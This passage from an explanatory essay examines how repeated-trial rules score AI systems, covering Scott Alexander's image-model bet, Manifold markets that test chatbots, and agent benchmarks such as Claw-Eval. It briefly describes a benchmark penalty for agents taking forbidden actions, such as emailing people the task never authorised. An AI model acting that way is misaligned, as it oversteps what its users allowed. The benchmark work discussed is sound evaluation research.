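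Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a July 2025 post on Alexander's blog, reproduces the terms. On 1 June 2025, one of the two would give five descriptions to the best image model available, with Alexander deciding which model that was. The descriptions asked for:

- in stained glass, a library where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a cat in a top hat, watched by a man in a factory
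- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, a fox wearing lipstick, held by an astronaut in space
- as pixel art, a farmer with a red basketball in his hands, inside a cathedral

The model would draw each of the five descriptions ten times. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the descriptions each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. If the bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would judge.

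This is a nested rule, with an at-least-once rule for each scene inside a majority rule across the five scenes. Suppose a model draws any of the scenes correctly with probability $p$ per picture, and the pictures are independent. The chance $q$ of at least one correct picture in ten is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^{10}$$

and the chance that at least three of the five scenes succeed is

$$10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

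The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three scenes succeed, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four.

| Correct pictures | A given scene succeeds | The model wins the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that gets one picture in ten right wins the bet for Alexander about three times in four. He has an even chance if the model gets 6.7% of its pictures right. Almost all of this leniency comes from allowing ten attempts at each scene. With a single picture per scene, the same model would get three or more of the five right less than 1% of the time.

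That leniency suited the disagreement reasonably well. Vitor had come close to saying that the models *couldn't* do this, and one genuine success is the right kind of evidence against that. A model with a 10% success rate is about 100 times as likely to win as one with a 1% rate, so the test separates models that sometimes succeed from those that almost never do. Models that sometimes succeed and models that usually succeed both tend to win, so the test does little to distinguish them.

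### The victory that Alexander took back

In September 2022, three months into a three-year bet, Alexander announced that he had won. By his scoring in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none of the five scenes right, Google's Parti got two, and Google's Imagen got three: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not produce pictures of people, so its scenes used robots instead.

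Parti drew a third scene correctly in its eleventh picture. Alexander didn't count it, and could hardly have done so when the terms already set the limit at ten in writing. If they had allowed eleven attempts, or left the number vague, he could have claimed two winning models.

Alexander did give himself extra chances by testing several models, starting long before the agreed date. If four models each had a 5% rate, each would have a 32% chance of winning, but the chance that at least one won would be 79%. He was entitled to choose the model, but the terms describe one test of one model on one day. An early loss also did not count against him, since he could wait for the next model.

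Readers objected mostly to the scoring. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, offered to have his staff check the pictures, and ten employees judged whether each one matched its description. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama, which had a globe-like object on its rear that might have been a bell. None thought the basketball player looked like a farmer.

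The company also asked people to describe the pictures without showing them the original wording. Nobody said the bell was on the llama's tail or mentioned lipstick on the fox. This is a good way to score a picture, because someone who has just read "a bell on its tail" will look for a bell and may find one. Alexander withdrew his claim. In a notice reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen*, he accepted that most people thought one or two scenes matched, not three, and apologised to Vitor.

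Generous scoring is especially harmful under an at-least-once rule, because every picture gives the scorer another chance to make a mistake. If a scorer wrongly accepts one bad picture in 20, a model that never draws any of the scenes correctly would win the bet 32% of the time, the same as an accurately scored model with a 5% success rate. By contrast, if Ana wrongly counted one reply in 20 as a clarifying question, a chatbot that never asked one would pass her majority of three less than 1% of the time.

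### Twenty-two per cent correct, and still a loss

The table above assumes that the five scenes are equally hard, but the next serious attempt shows that they can differ widely in difficulty. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) tested two newer models, again with human raters. Midjourney got all 50 pictures wrong. DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine of ten attempts and the farmer in two of ten, but never drew the llama, the raven or the astronaut correctly in ten attempts at each.

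That makes 11 correct pictures out of 50, or 22%. At that rate in every scene, the model would have won more than 99% of the time. It lost because nine good pictures of the cat counted no more than one. An average over unequal tasks can hide how unevenly the successes are spread, as Huang and colleagues warned about agent benchmarks.

The loss was narrower than the three zeros suggest. DALL-E 3 had already succeeded on two scenes, so one correct picture among the other 30 would have won the bet. If its true success rate on the remaining three scenes had been 5%, it would have had a 79% chance of winning. At 2%, the chance would have been 45%. The failure is therefore decent evidence that DALL-E 3 rarely managed these scenes, but it doesn't show that it never could.

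The community forecast for Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win at 90%, but the answer was no. The question depended on whether Chen was satisfied, so forecasters had to predict how a strict grader would judge the results as well as how the technology would develop.

By late 2024, even friendly graders disagreed about the count. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Google's next model with four scenes, based on only four pictures of each. Alexander, apparently judging the same pictures, gave it three, because the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. Three would have been enough to win the bet, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the result, so he let the bet run until its end date.

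### Five out of five

On 1 June 2025, a reader gave the five descriptions to ChatGPT's 4o image generator. Alexander reports that it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's overall yellow tint.

The bet could be won with far less than this, so the count is much better evidence than the win. A model that draws such scenes correctly half the time would almost certainly win the bet, and one that does so 10% of the time would win 77% of the time, so Alexander's win favours the better model by a factor of only 1.3. Five correct pictures in five attempts favour it by a factor of $(0.5/0.1)^5$, or 3,125. This takes "on the first try" at face value. If several readers had tried and only the most successful had written in, the factor would be smaller. If the scenes are equally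 hard, the exact 95% interval for 4o's success rate runs from 0.48 to 1.

Alexander later drew a similar distinction. He thought the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models, which had got some pictures right by coincidence, whereas 4o "just works". The rule he had agreed to could not distinguish between the two kinds of model. If Imagen had happened to produce one more clear success in each of two scenes in 2022, he would have won with a model he later considered unreliable.

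Alexander reads the win as support for his view that understanding is sufficiently deep pattern-matching, and that people who call a task impossible without "real understanding" keep losing. In 2022 he made a weaker claim in *Open Thread 242*, where he called Imagen's pictures only "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough and accepted that five examples limit how sure anyone can be.

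Vitor's 2022 prediction was about truly solving the problem, a much higher standard than the bet's terms set. A reader commenting under a post by Gary Marcus (2022), a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, said the bet's standard was very low. The arithmetic supports this complaint, but it applies much less to the 2025 result, in which 4o apparently needed one picture per scene.

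In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus grants that Alexander won on the specifics but denies that this shows mastery of compositionality. Drawing each scene a thousand times wouldn't answer him, because it would only give a more precise success rate for those five descriptions, and he is asking about all the other descriptions someone might write. For that question, the five descriptions are only five observations, however many pictures anyone draws. They also aren't a random sample, because Alexander chose them himself.

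The five descriptions had also been public for three years, and commenters on Astral Codex Ten wondered whether OpenAI had trained on them. Alexander seems to have replied that the models do about as well on other prompts of similar difficulty, but the reply gives no counts. One commenter changed the details of a block-stacking picture that Marcus had once used as an example of failure, and reported that ChatGPT got the new version right. Alexander also asked 4o for a harder picture, of a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a set headline, and on its shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth. He reported that 4o couldn't get it quite right.

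## Prediction markets that test chatbots

A prediction market lets people buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. On Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called mana, the person who writes a question usually also decides how it resolves.

For some of these questions, the creator runs a test much like Ana and Ben's on a chatbot and scores it alone. Most traders are strangers who have only the written rule to go on, so its exact wording matters more than it did for Alexander and Vitor, who could ask each other what they meant.

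### Eight successes in ten, every December

One market creator disliked that chatbots put every detail of a request into the answer. In the test for Manifold's *When will the top chatbot stop mentioning unimportant details from the prompt?*, the chatbot has to imagine a random person who is 40, speaks English as a first language, watched Sesame Street as a child, showers in the evening, eats cereal for breakfast and wears a watch. It then has to write what that person would most likely say if asked to describe themselves in a few sentences. Hardly anyone would mention when they shower, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reply included all six facts.

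Each December, the creator is to give this prompt ten times to the chatbot at the top of a public leaderboard, shuffling the facts each time. A reply succeeds if it leaves out Sesame Street, showering, cereal and the watch. If at least eight of the ten succeed, that year and all later years resolve YES. In December 2025 the market was still open, with 2025 at 41% and 2026 at 50%, and only three people had traded.

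For a chatbot with success rate $p$, the chance of passing in one December is

$$45p^8(1-p)^2 + 10p^9(1-p) + p^{10}$$

| Success rate $p$ | Passes in a given year | Passes at least once in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 99.7% |

In a single year the test is fairly strict, since a chatbot that succeeds 60% of the time passes only about one year in six. But a pass also settles the question for every later year, while a failure leaves later years open. If the leading chatbots stayed at 60% for five years, there would be a 60% chance of at least one pass. Anyone who then read "resolved YES" would probably conclude that chatbots had got over the habit, even though they had not improved.

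The rule makes sense if a habit that disappears does not return, but a similar market suggests that habits can come and go. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 like to delve?* concerned a word that ChatGPT was notorious for overusing. The creator would ask for the same article introduction ten times, and the market would resolve YES if "delve" appeared in at least five replies. According to Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. The Manifold market resolved NO the next day, after none of the ten replies contained "delve". A model that used the word in half its replies would produce that result only once in 1,024 tests, although the exact 95% confidence interval still allows a rate of up to 31%.

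One trader had run the same request ten times on each of several older models. GPT-4 Turbo used "delve" in five replies, the later GPT-4o in nine, and GPT-4.1 in none. The rise from five to nine could be chance, but if it was real, a yearly test could have led people to conclude that the habit was gone just before it returned.

The trader's counts also disagreed with the creator's. For GPT-3.5, the creator reported ten "delves" in ten replies and the trader reported one. If the true success rate were the same in both sets, a gap that wide would occur only about once in 8,000 comparisons, so they were almost certainly testing different things. The trader suspected that the ChatGPT app adds hidden instructions. For GPT-4, the counts were eight and five, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time.

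### Eighteen clean games in twenty

In the Numbers Game, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever brings the total to 30 or more wins. A player who leaves the total between 20 and 29 lets the opponent win on the next turn, so a sensible player keeps it at 19 or below until a winning move is available. A player can always avoid this mistake unless the total is already 19, when every choice takes it into that range.

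Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made unforced mistakes in practically every game. The market's creator planned to play 20 games against GPT-5, choosing numbers at random, and resolve YES if GPT-5 avoided such mistakes in at least 90% of them. Because the creator's choices would be random, the test counts GPT-5's errors and not its wins. In July 2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out, the market price was 66%.

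A model that plays 95% of its games cleanly would pass this test 92% of the time, and one that plays 80% cleanly would pass 21% of the time. A model with a success rate of exactly 90% meets the creator's standard but would pass only 68% of the time, because 18 clean games in 20 is its average result and it often falls slightly short.

More games would not fix this. Over 200 games, with 180 as the threshold, the same model would pass about 56% of the time. A model whose true rate equals the threshold always has a roughly even chance of passing. A better test sets the threshold between two rates that it should tell apart. With a threshold of 17 clean games in 20, a model that plays 90% of its games cleanly would pass 87% of the time, and one that plays 70% cleanly would pass 11% of the time.

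A trader pointed out a more basic problem with the sentence setting the threshold, which can be read two ways. It could mean that GPT-5 must avoid mistakes in at least 90% of games, or that it fails only if it makes mistakes in at least 90% of them, in which case three games without mistakes would be enough. The second reading fits the title, which is only about whether the model is "a tiny bit" strategic.

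A model that plays half its games without an unforced mistake has a 0.02% chance of passing under the first reading and a 99.98% chance under the second. Passing under the second, more lenient reading would also show almost nothing, because a program that chose every number at random would pass about 95% of the time. Such a program would play about 28% of its games without an unforced mistake, if failing to take an available win counts as one. The 66% price therefore depended on guesses about both how well GPT-5 would play and what the creator meant.

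### Three new problems in five

The website Project Euler publishes mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2* covered the first five problems to appear after the model's public debut, so the model couldn't have seen them in training. The model would have up to three attempts at each problem and three hours of computing time. The market would resolve according to the first public report of such a test. In December 2025 it was still open, at 63%.

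This rule is nested, like the one in the picture bet. A model passes a problem by solving it at least once, and it must pass a majority of the five problems. How much the extra attempts help depends on how likely a model is to solve a problem it has already failed once.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 four times on each of 20 recent Project Euler problems, letting it write and run code, and 55% of its answers were correct. If its chance of success were 55% on every attempt at every problem, it would solve a given problem within three attempts 91% of the time and win the market 99% of the time. If instead it always solved 55% of problems and never solved the rest, second and third attempts would not help, and it would win 59% of the time.

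An older result from a different set of problems falls between these extremes. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it should have solved about 11 across the two runs. The runs used different software, so the second wasn't an exact repeat of the first, but the result suggests that extra attempts help, though much less than the simple formula implies.

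The 55% is also less certain than it looks. Balunovic and colleagues give a margin of 10.9 percentage points, which treats all 80 answers as independent. If the four answers to each problem always agreed, there would effectively be only 20 observations and the margin would be about 22 points.

A trader noted that none of these 20 problems could settle the market because they all came out before GPT-5. New problems keep coming out, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes weekly updates to MathArena's Project Euler evaluation. But a report in MathArena's format would use four runs, while the market allows three attempts. The market also has no stated rule on whether the model may run code.

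### What the question leaves out

Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, has complained that most questions about AI benchmarks don't specify whether they allow web search or an "N-trajectory majority vote". Such a vote means running the model N times on a problem and submitting the most common answer.

The omission matters because, as with Condorcet's jurors, a majority vote can raise or lower the score without any change to the model. It also leaves unclear whether a model that produces 32 answers and submits the most common one has had one attempt or 32. If each majority vote counts as one attempt, the market's three attempts could mean running the model 96 times on each problem.

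Pfau, a trader, guesses that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold are ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than ten percentage points. He thinks it would be easy to halve the rate of ambiguity but hard to get it down to 5%. For Manifold, he suggests letting users vote on whether a question is well defined, or giving a badge to creators who have answered every query about their rules.

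One market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy*, closed this gap by accepting a score obtained "using any method". It used the same definition of "next major LLM" for a test of graduate-level science questions, and its description cited an earlier model's result from a majority vote over 32 runs. It resolved YES on 28 August 2025.

The rules of both markets set the number of attempts precisely but defined the model less clearly, so people could bet on different models. The definition covered the next OpenAI model that staff consistently called "GPT-4.5" or "GPT-5", along with any that qualified through a test of computing power or a poll of the creator's Twitter followers. One trader asked whether o1 qualified. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 before GPT-5, so on a literal reading GPT-4.5 was the model to test, but traders in both markets ended up discussing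 GPT-5.

### One game of chess per model

The chess market, Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?*, has the smallest test of the four. Its creator, rated about 1900 by FIDE, the international chess federation, plays one rapid game against each major new language model. Under the rules, he plays White and gives the model the position and the list of moves at every turn. The model may not use tools, and it loses if it makes three illegal moves. Each model has its own option, which resolves YES if the model wins, NO if it loses, and at 50% for a draw.

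By April 2026 he had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.2 and 5.4, and Meta's Muse Spark, which lost by making illegal moves. He later beat GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.

One game gives very little information about a model's success rate. The exact 95% interval for its chance of winning runs from 0% to 97.5% after a single loss, and from 2.5% to 100% after a single win. If all eight of these models had the same chance of winning, eight losses would still be consistent with a rate of up to 37%. A trader in another chess market on Manifold reported a 20-game match between Opus 4.5 and a chess engine set to a rating of 1800. The model won none, and apparently lost most of the games by making illegal moves. With no wins in 20 games, the upper limit is about 17%.

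The moves are better evidence than the result. The model made between 15 and 29 moves in each of these eight games, and the creator published them all with comments. He reported that Opus 4.7 played well until it lost a bishop on move 15. In the GPT-5.5 game, he missed a strong move, and the model then passed up an endgame he might have lost. One different move could have reversed the result of that game, but readers of the game record would still have seen both players make serious mistakes.

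Traders can also bet on whether *any* model announced before a given year will beat him. The creator once converted the prices of these options into chess ratings. The standard formula for a player with rating $R$ against an opponent with a rating of 1900 is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(1900-R)/400}}$$

where $E$ is the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. He put the price in place of $E$ and solved for $R$. The table gives his figures, along with the prices in April 2026.

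| Any model announced before | Price when he converted it | Rating | Price in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 1900 | 21% |
| 2028 | 69% | 2039 | 46% |
| 2029 | 85% | 2202 | 78% |
| 2030 | 91% | 2302 | 79% |

He called the ratings rough upper bounds, because he may play several models in a year and one win settles all the later options. He also noted that traders bet play money, and that long-term bets tie it up.

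The upper bounds could be far too high. If every model had only a 5% chance of beating him, its rating would be about 1390 if we ignore draws, more than 500 points below his own. Over 20 games, the chance that a model wins at least once would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. By the same reasoning, traders should pay 50% if they expect 20 games against models rated about 1320, but the formula would convert that price to a rating of 1900.

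Draws distort the conversion in the other direction, because they count for half in the formula but nothing in the "any model" options. A model that drew often would therefore be stronger than the price suggests. With many games to come, the repeated attempts probably have a larger effect than the draws.

### Judges with shares in the result

The creator of the chess market trades in it. Manifold shows NO purchases of 5,413 to 7,949 mana beside five of his six game reports up to April 2026. NO pays out when he wins, so these bets give him a reason to play his best, as the test requires. If he held YES shares, he could profit by losing on purpose. He also publishes the moves, and he can't declare an early win unless a friend agrees that the model's position is lost.

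He can still affect the value of his shares, for example by choosing which models to play and whether to play a second model from the same series. A creator in his position could also finish a game and trade on the result before announcing it. The displayed purchases don't show whether he bought before or after playing, and no trader appears to have accused him of anything.

The creator of the irrelevant-details market also reserved the right to bet, saying the rule is pretty unambiguous. A clear rule limits how far a biased judge can skew the scoring, but it doesn't stop the judge from running the test again. If the chatbot's success rate is 0.6, a single set of ten queries passes 17% of the time. A creator who held YES shares and privately ran three sets could publish a passing set of genuine replies 42% of the time.

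This again means repeating a test until it succeeds, but here the other traders don't know about the failures. Publishing all ten replies from the successful test wouldn't reveal them. It would help to announce the time of the test beforehand and run it on a live stream, or to ask someone who holds no shares to run it.

Some creators don't bet in their own markets. The creator of another GPT-5 market on Manifold promised not to, to avoid a conflict of interest. *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends the same separation for professional evaluations, and says third parties with no stake in the results should run them. That may be hard to require on a hobby site, where the person willing to play chess against every new model probably also enjoys betting on it. At a minimum, traders should know whether the judge holds shares, and on which side.

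### Rules that change after people have bet

Detailed rules called *resolution criteria* determine how a prediction market resolves. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the Astral Codex Ten blog, describes a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power, which counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". It is unclear whether being stuck in a lift for half an hour would count. Thousands of markets resolve each month, so a few will depend on similarly trivial events.

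Market creators therefore clarify their rules as questions come up, and a clarification can change the value of shares people already hold. In May 2025 the creator of the chess market explained that draws would not count towards the "any model" options, although they count for half in the options for single models. If a model has a 5% chance of winning and a 10% chance of drawing, a share in its own option is worth 10% of the full payout, but the model adds only a 5% chance of a YES in an "any model" option. Anyone who had assumed that draws counted for half in both had paid too much for "any model" shares.

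In April 2026 he added an option for Claude Mythos and said it would resolve YES if any version won. He soon narrowed this to the first generation that Anthropic released. Both rules are reasonable, but the first would also have counted wins by later generations.

Larger markets have had the same trouble. Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* grew quickly with an unclear description, according to its creator, who added clarifications in March 2023. A near-duplicate on Manifold carries a warning that the site's AI-written summaries of rule changes aren't binding and may contain mistakes. A trader may then have to reconcile the original description, the creator's comments and the summary.

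Even a flawed fixed test is better than the usual alternative, which is to let the market's creator judge the result. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* was to resolve YES if the creator judged that GPT-5 solved a type of symbol puzzle with "good consistency". The description sets a minimum length for the puzzles but no number of trials or required score. If GPT-5 solved seven puzzles out of ten, traders could disagree about whether that was consistent, and no rule would settle it.

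The "delve" market tested one word in one request, and its creator could as easily have set the threshold at four or six. But everyone could read the rule before trading, and anyone with access to GPT-5 could repeat the test. Even a crude rule, if it is public, lets people argue about whether the test is good before anyone knows who would gain. Another sentence or two in the description would answer much of Pfau's complaint by stating which model the creator will test, which tools it may use and how many runs make up one attempt.

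## Three runs of every task in agent benchmarks

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as sorting an inbox or fixing a bug, and a method for deciding whether an AI agent completed each one. Every model gets the same tasks under the same conditions, so researchers can compare the scores. Many researchers run each task once, but some now run it three times. Running each of 200 tasks three times makes 600 runs, and researchers mostly want the average over all 600.

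### How Claw-Eval scores three runs

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on up to 300 tasks. In 161 general tasks, the agent works with files and simulated services such as email and calendars. Another 101 tasks involve video, images or documents, and only the nine models that can process images attempted them. The remaining 38 are consultations with a simulated user who reveals key facts only when asked. Each model attempted each of its tasks three times at temperature zero, in a fresh copy of the environment each time.

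Each run gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}})$$

The safety term falls to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action, such as emailing someone the task never authorised. Robustness is the share of faulty tools that the agent eventually gets to work, and it equals 1 if nothing goes wrong. A run passes if it scores at least 0.75. In the main tests the researchers introduced no faults, so robustness normally added 0.2 to the score and an agent needed only about 69% of the completion marks to pass.

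Ye and colleagues report the average score, Pass@3 (the share of tasks passed at least once in three runs), and Pass^3 (the share passed in all three). The table gives some of their results for the general tasks.

| Model | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Passed once or twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0% |
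| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 34.8% | 6.8% | 28.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 130 of the 161 tasks at least once, but Opus passed 114 of them every time and Gemini only 90. The two models therefore tie if one pass in three runs is enough, while Opus leads by 15 percentage points if all three runs must pass. The published totals don't include a majority-of-three score. Gemini's could be anywhere from 55.9% to 80.8%, depending on how many of the 40 tasks it passed only once or twice were passed twice.

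Models with similar average scores can also differ in how consistently they pass. On the consultations, MiMo V2 Omni averaged 65.4% and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 64.0%, but DeepSeek passed 31.6% of the tasks on every run and MiMo only 15.8%.

### Moving the pass mark

A pass mark of 0.75 would count a score of 0.74 as a failure and 0.76 as a success, so the choice of mark affects the ranking. Ye and colleagues recalculated Pass^3 with different marks and compared each new ranking with the original using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Identical rankings score 1.

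| Pass mark | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Fourteen models make 91 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.89 means about five pairs change order, and 0.74 means about twelve. So the broad order doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.75, but whether one model ranks just above another might.

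How much a model may reason before acting can matter more. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every run on 34.2% of the general tasks with a medium reasoning budget and on 55.9% with a high one. GPT-5.4's rate hardly changed, from 61.5% on medium to 60.2% on high.

### Estimating the two rules from more runs

With exactly three runs per task, Pass@3 and Pass^3 are simple counts. A researcher who has run a task ten times can estimate them more precisely by using all ten runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, the standard estimates for $k$ attempts are

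$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. The formula for pass^k gives the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. The formula for pass@k subtracts the share in which every run failed. Both estimates are *unbiased*, which means that over many repetitions of the whole experiment they average out to the true probability.

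Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$, which gives $(c/n)^k$, is a biased way to estimate pass^k. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing agents on simulated customers, uses the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. For $k=8$, only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs contains no failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%, while $(c/n)^k$ gives $0.8^8$, or 16.8%.

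The shortcut gives an answer that is too high on average because it uses the observed success rate, which varies from one experiment to the next, instead of the true rate. Milletarì and Kundu explain that taking a power inflates the overestimates more than it shrinks the underestimates. An agent with a true success rate of 0.8 has a 16.8% chance of eight successes in a row, but the shortcut averages 28.7% over many ten-run experiments. The unbiased formula averages 16.8%.

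An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. With ten runs and $k=8$, the formula can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Agarwal and colleagues take their 2.2% too literally, as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. It comes from eight successes in ten runs, which give an exact 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.97 for the success rate, so the chance of eight good experiences in a row could be anywhere from 0.2% to about 80%.

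The same problem affects their experiment with a customer-support agent, which they ran 16 times on each combination of a task and a simulated personality. When the task was to check whether a customer could have a refund, the agent succeeded in 88% to 94% of runs, but pass^8 was only 23% to 50%. They present this as a gap between demonstrations and real use, but these pass^8 scores correspond to only one or two failures in 16 runs. The formula gives 100% for no failures, 50% for one and 23% for two.

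These jumps matter much less on a benchmark, because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. The shortcut's bias doesn't cancel this way. With three runs, it counts a task the agent solved twice as 30% of a full pass. If Gemini passed all 40 of its mixed tasks twice, the shortcut would raise its Pass^3 from 55.9% to 63.3%.

### A gap that arithmetic can produce

If an agent has a 0.7 chance of success on each run, it should solve about 97% of its tasks at least once in three runs and about 34% every time. Anyone could calculate these figures without testing an agent, so the gap between them is not a discovery about how unreliable agents are.

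A real benchmark is also unlikely to produce these two figures together, because they require a success rate of about 70% on *every* task. When tasks differ in difficulty, some are nearly always solved and others almost never, which brings Pass@3 and Pass^3 closer together. On Claw-Eval's general tasks and consultations combined, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Pass@3 of 82.4% and a Pass^3 of 70.4%, which implies that between 74% and 78% of its runs passed. If every task had a success rate in that range, Pass@3 would have been at least 98% and Pass^3 at most 48%, a gap of at least 50 points instead of the actual 12.

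Arithmetic also explains part of another Claw-Eval result. Ye and colleagues made calls to the simulated services fail at random, which lowered Pass^3 much more than Pass@3. When each call had a 60% chance of failing, Opus 4.6's Pass@3 fell by about 4 points, to 77%, while its Pass^3 fell by 14 points, to 56.5%. The largest fall in Pass^3 among the three models in that test was 24 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that such faults damage consistency far more than peak capability.

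A drop in the success rate alone could produce the same pattern. If an agent's success rate on a task drops from 95% to 85%, its chance of succeeding at least once in three runs falls by 0.3 points, while its chance of succeeding every time falls by 24 points. (For a task the agent rarely solves, the at-least-once figure is more sensitive.) Users who need every run to work will notice the difference, but the result doesn't show that the faults harmed consistency as a separate quality.

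### How far apart two single runs can be

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three openly available models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on programming; and the larger Devstral 2. They ran each model at two temperatures and in two *scaffolds*, the software that carries out an agent's commands and returns the results. Within a single one of these twelve setups, the best and worst runs differed by up to 6 points.

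In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the 500 bugs on average, but its ten runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A researcher who ran it once before and once after a change could easily see a gain of two or three points even if the change did nothing.

The runs usually diverged very early. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature zero. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

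Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times, calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement, and reporting pass@k and pass^k as well as the average. For the calculation, they assume that the benchmark score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in their experiment. They set the chance of detecting a real difference at 80% and the risk of a false alarm at 5%.

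| Difference between two agents | Runs of the benchmark per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

By the same formula, three runs per agent can detect a difference as small as about 3.4 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, the score would vary more between runs, and the smallest detectable difference would be nearly 8 points.

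On Claw-Eval's general tasks, the average score had a median standard deviation of 1.2 points across the three runs. Ye and colleagues say this is much smaller than the gaps between models. That is true of models far apart in the ranking, but six of the 13 gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than 1.2 points.

### Always, sometimes and never

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It solved about 36% of the tasks every time and about 78% at least once, so it solved about 42% only some of the time.

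These categories depend on the number of runs. When the researchers ran the same agent three times per task, it solved 45% of the tasks in all three runs. The extra nine points presumably come from tasks that the agent usually solves, since three runs give it fewer chances to fail. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, it has a 51% chance of succeeding in all of three runs and an 11% chance of succeeding in all of ten.

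The study also examined why the agents were inconsistent. Setting the temperature to zero and using calculations that don't depend on batch size removed the randomness from the models' choices. Pass^3 then rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. All three still solved some tasks in only some of their runs, probably because the desktop didn't respond identically every time.

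The researchers got more consistent gains when they rewrote each task to spell out what the automatic checker would look for. Pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi K2.5. So some of the inconsistency came from vague tasks, which an agent could reasonably interpret one way in one run and another way in the next.

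To compare two settings, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted the tasks that became reliable (solved in all three runs) and subtracted those that stopped being reliable. For Claude, the clearer instructions produced a net gain of 22 tasks. McNemar's test then checks whether the changes are more lopsided than luck would explain. Ana needs the same kind of before-and-after comparison, but this one is much stronger because it uses hundreds of tasks and she has only one.

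### Task-to-task and run-to-run variation

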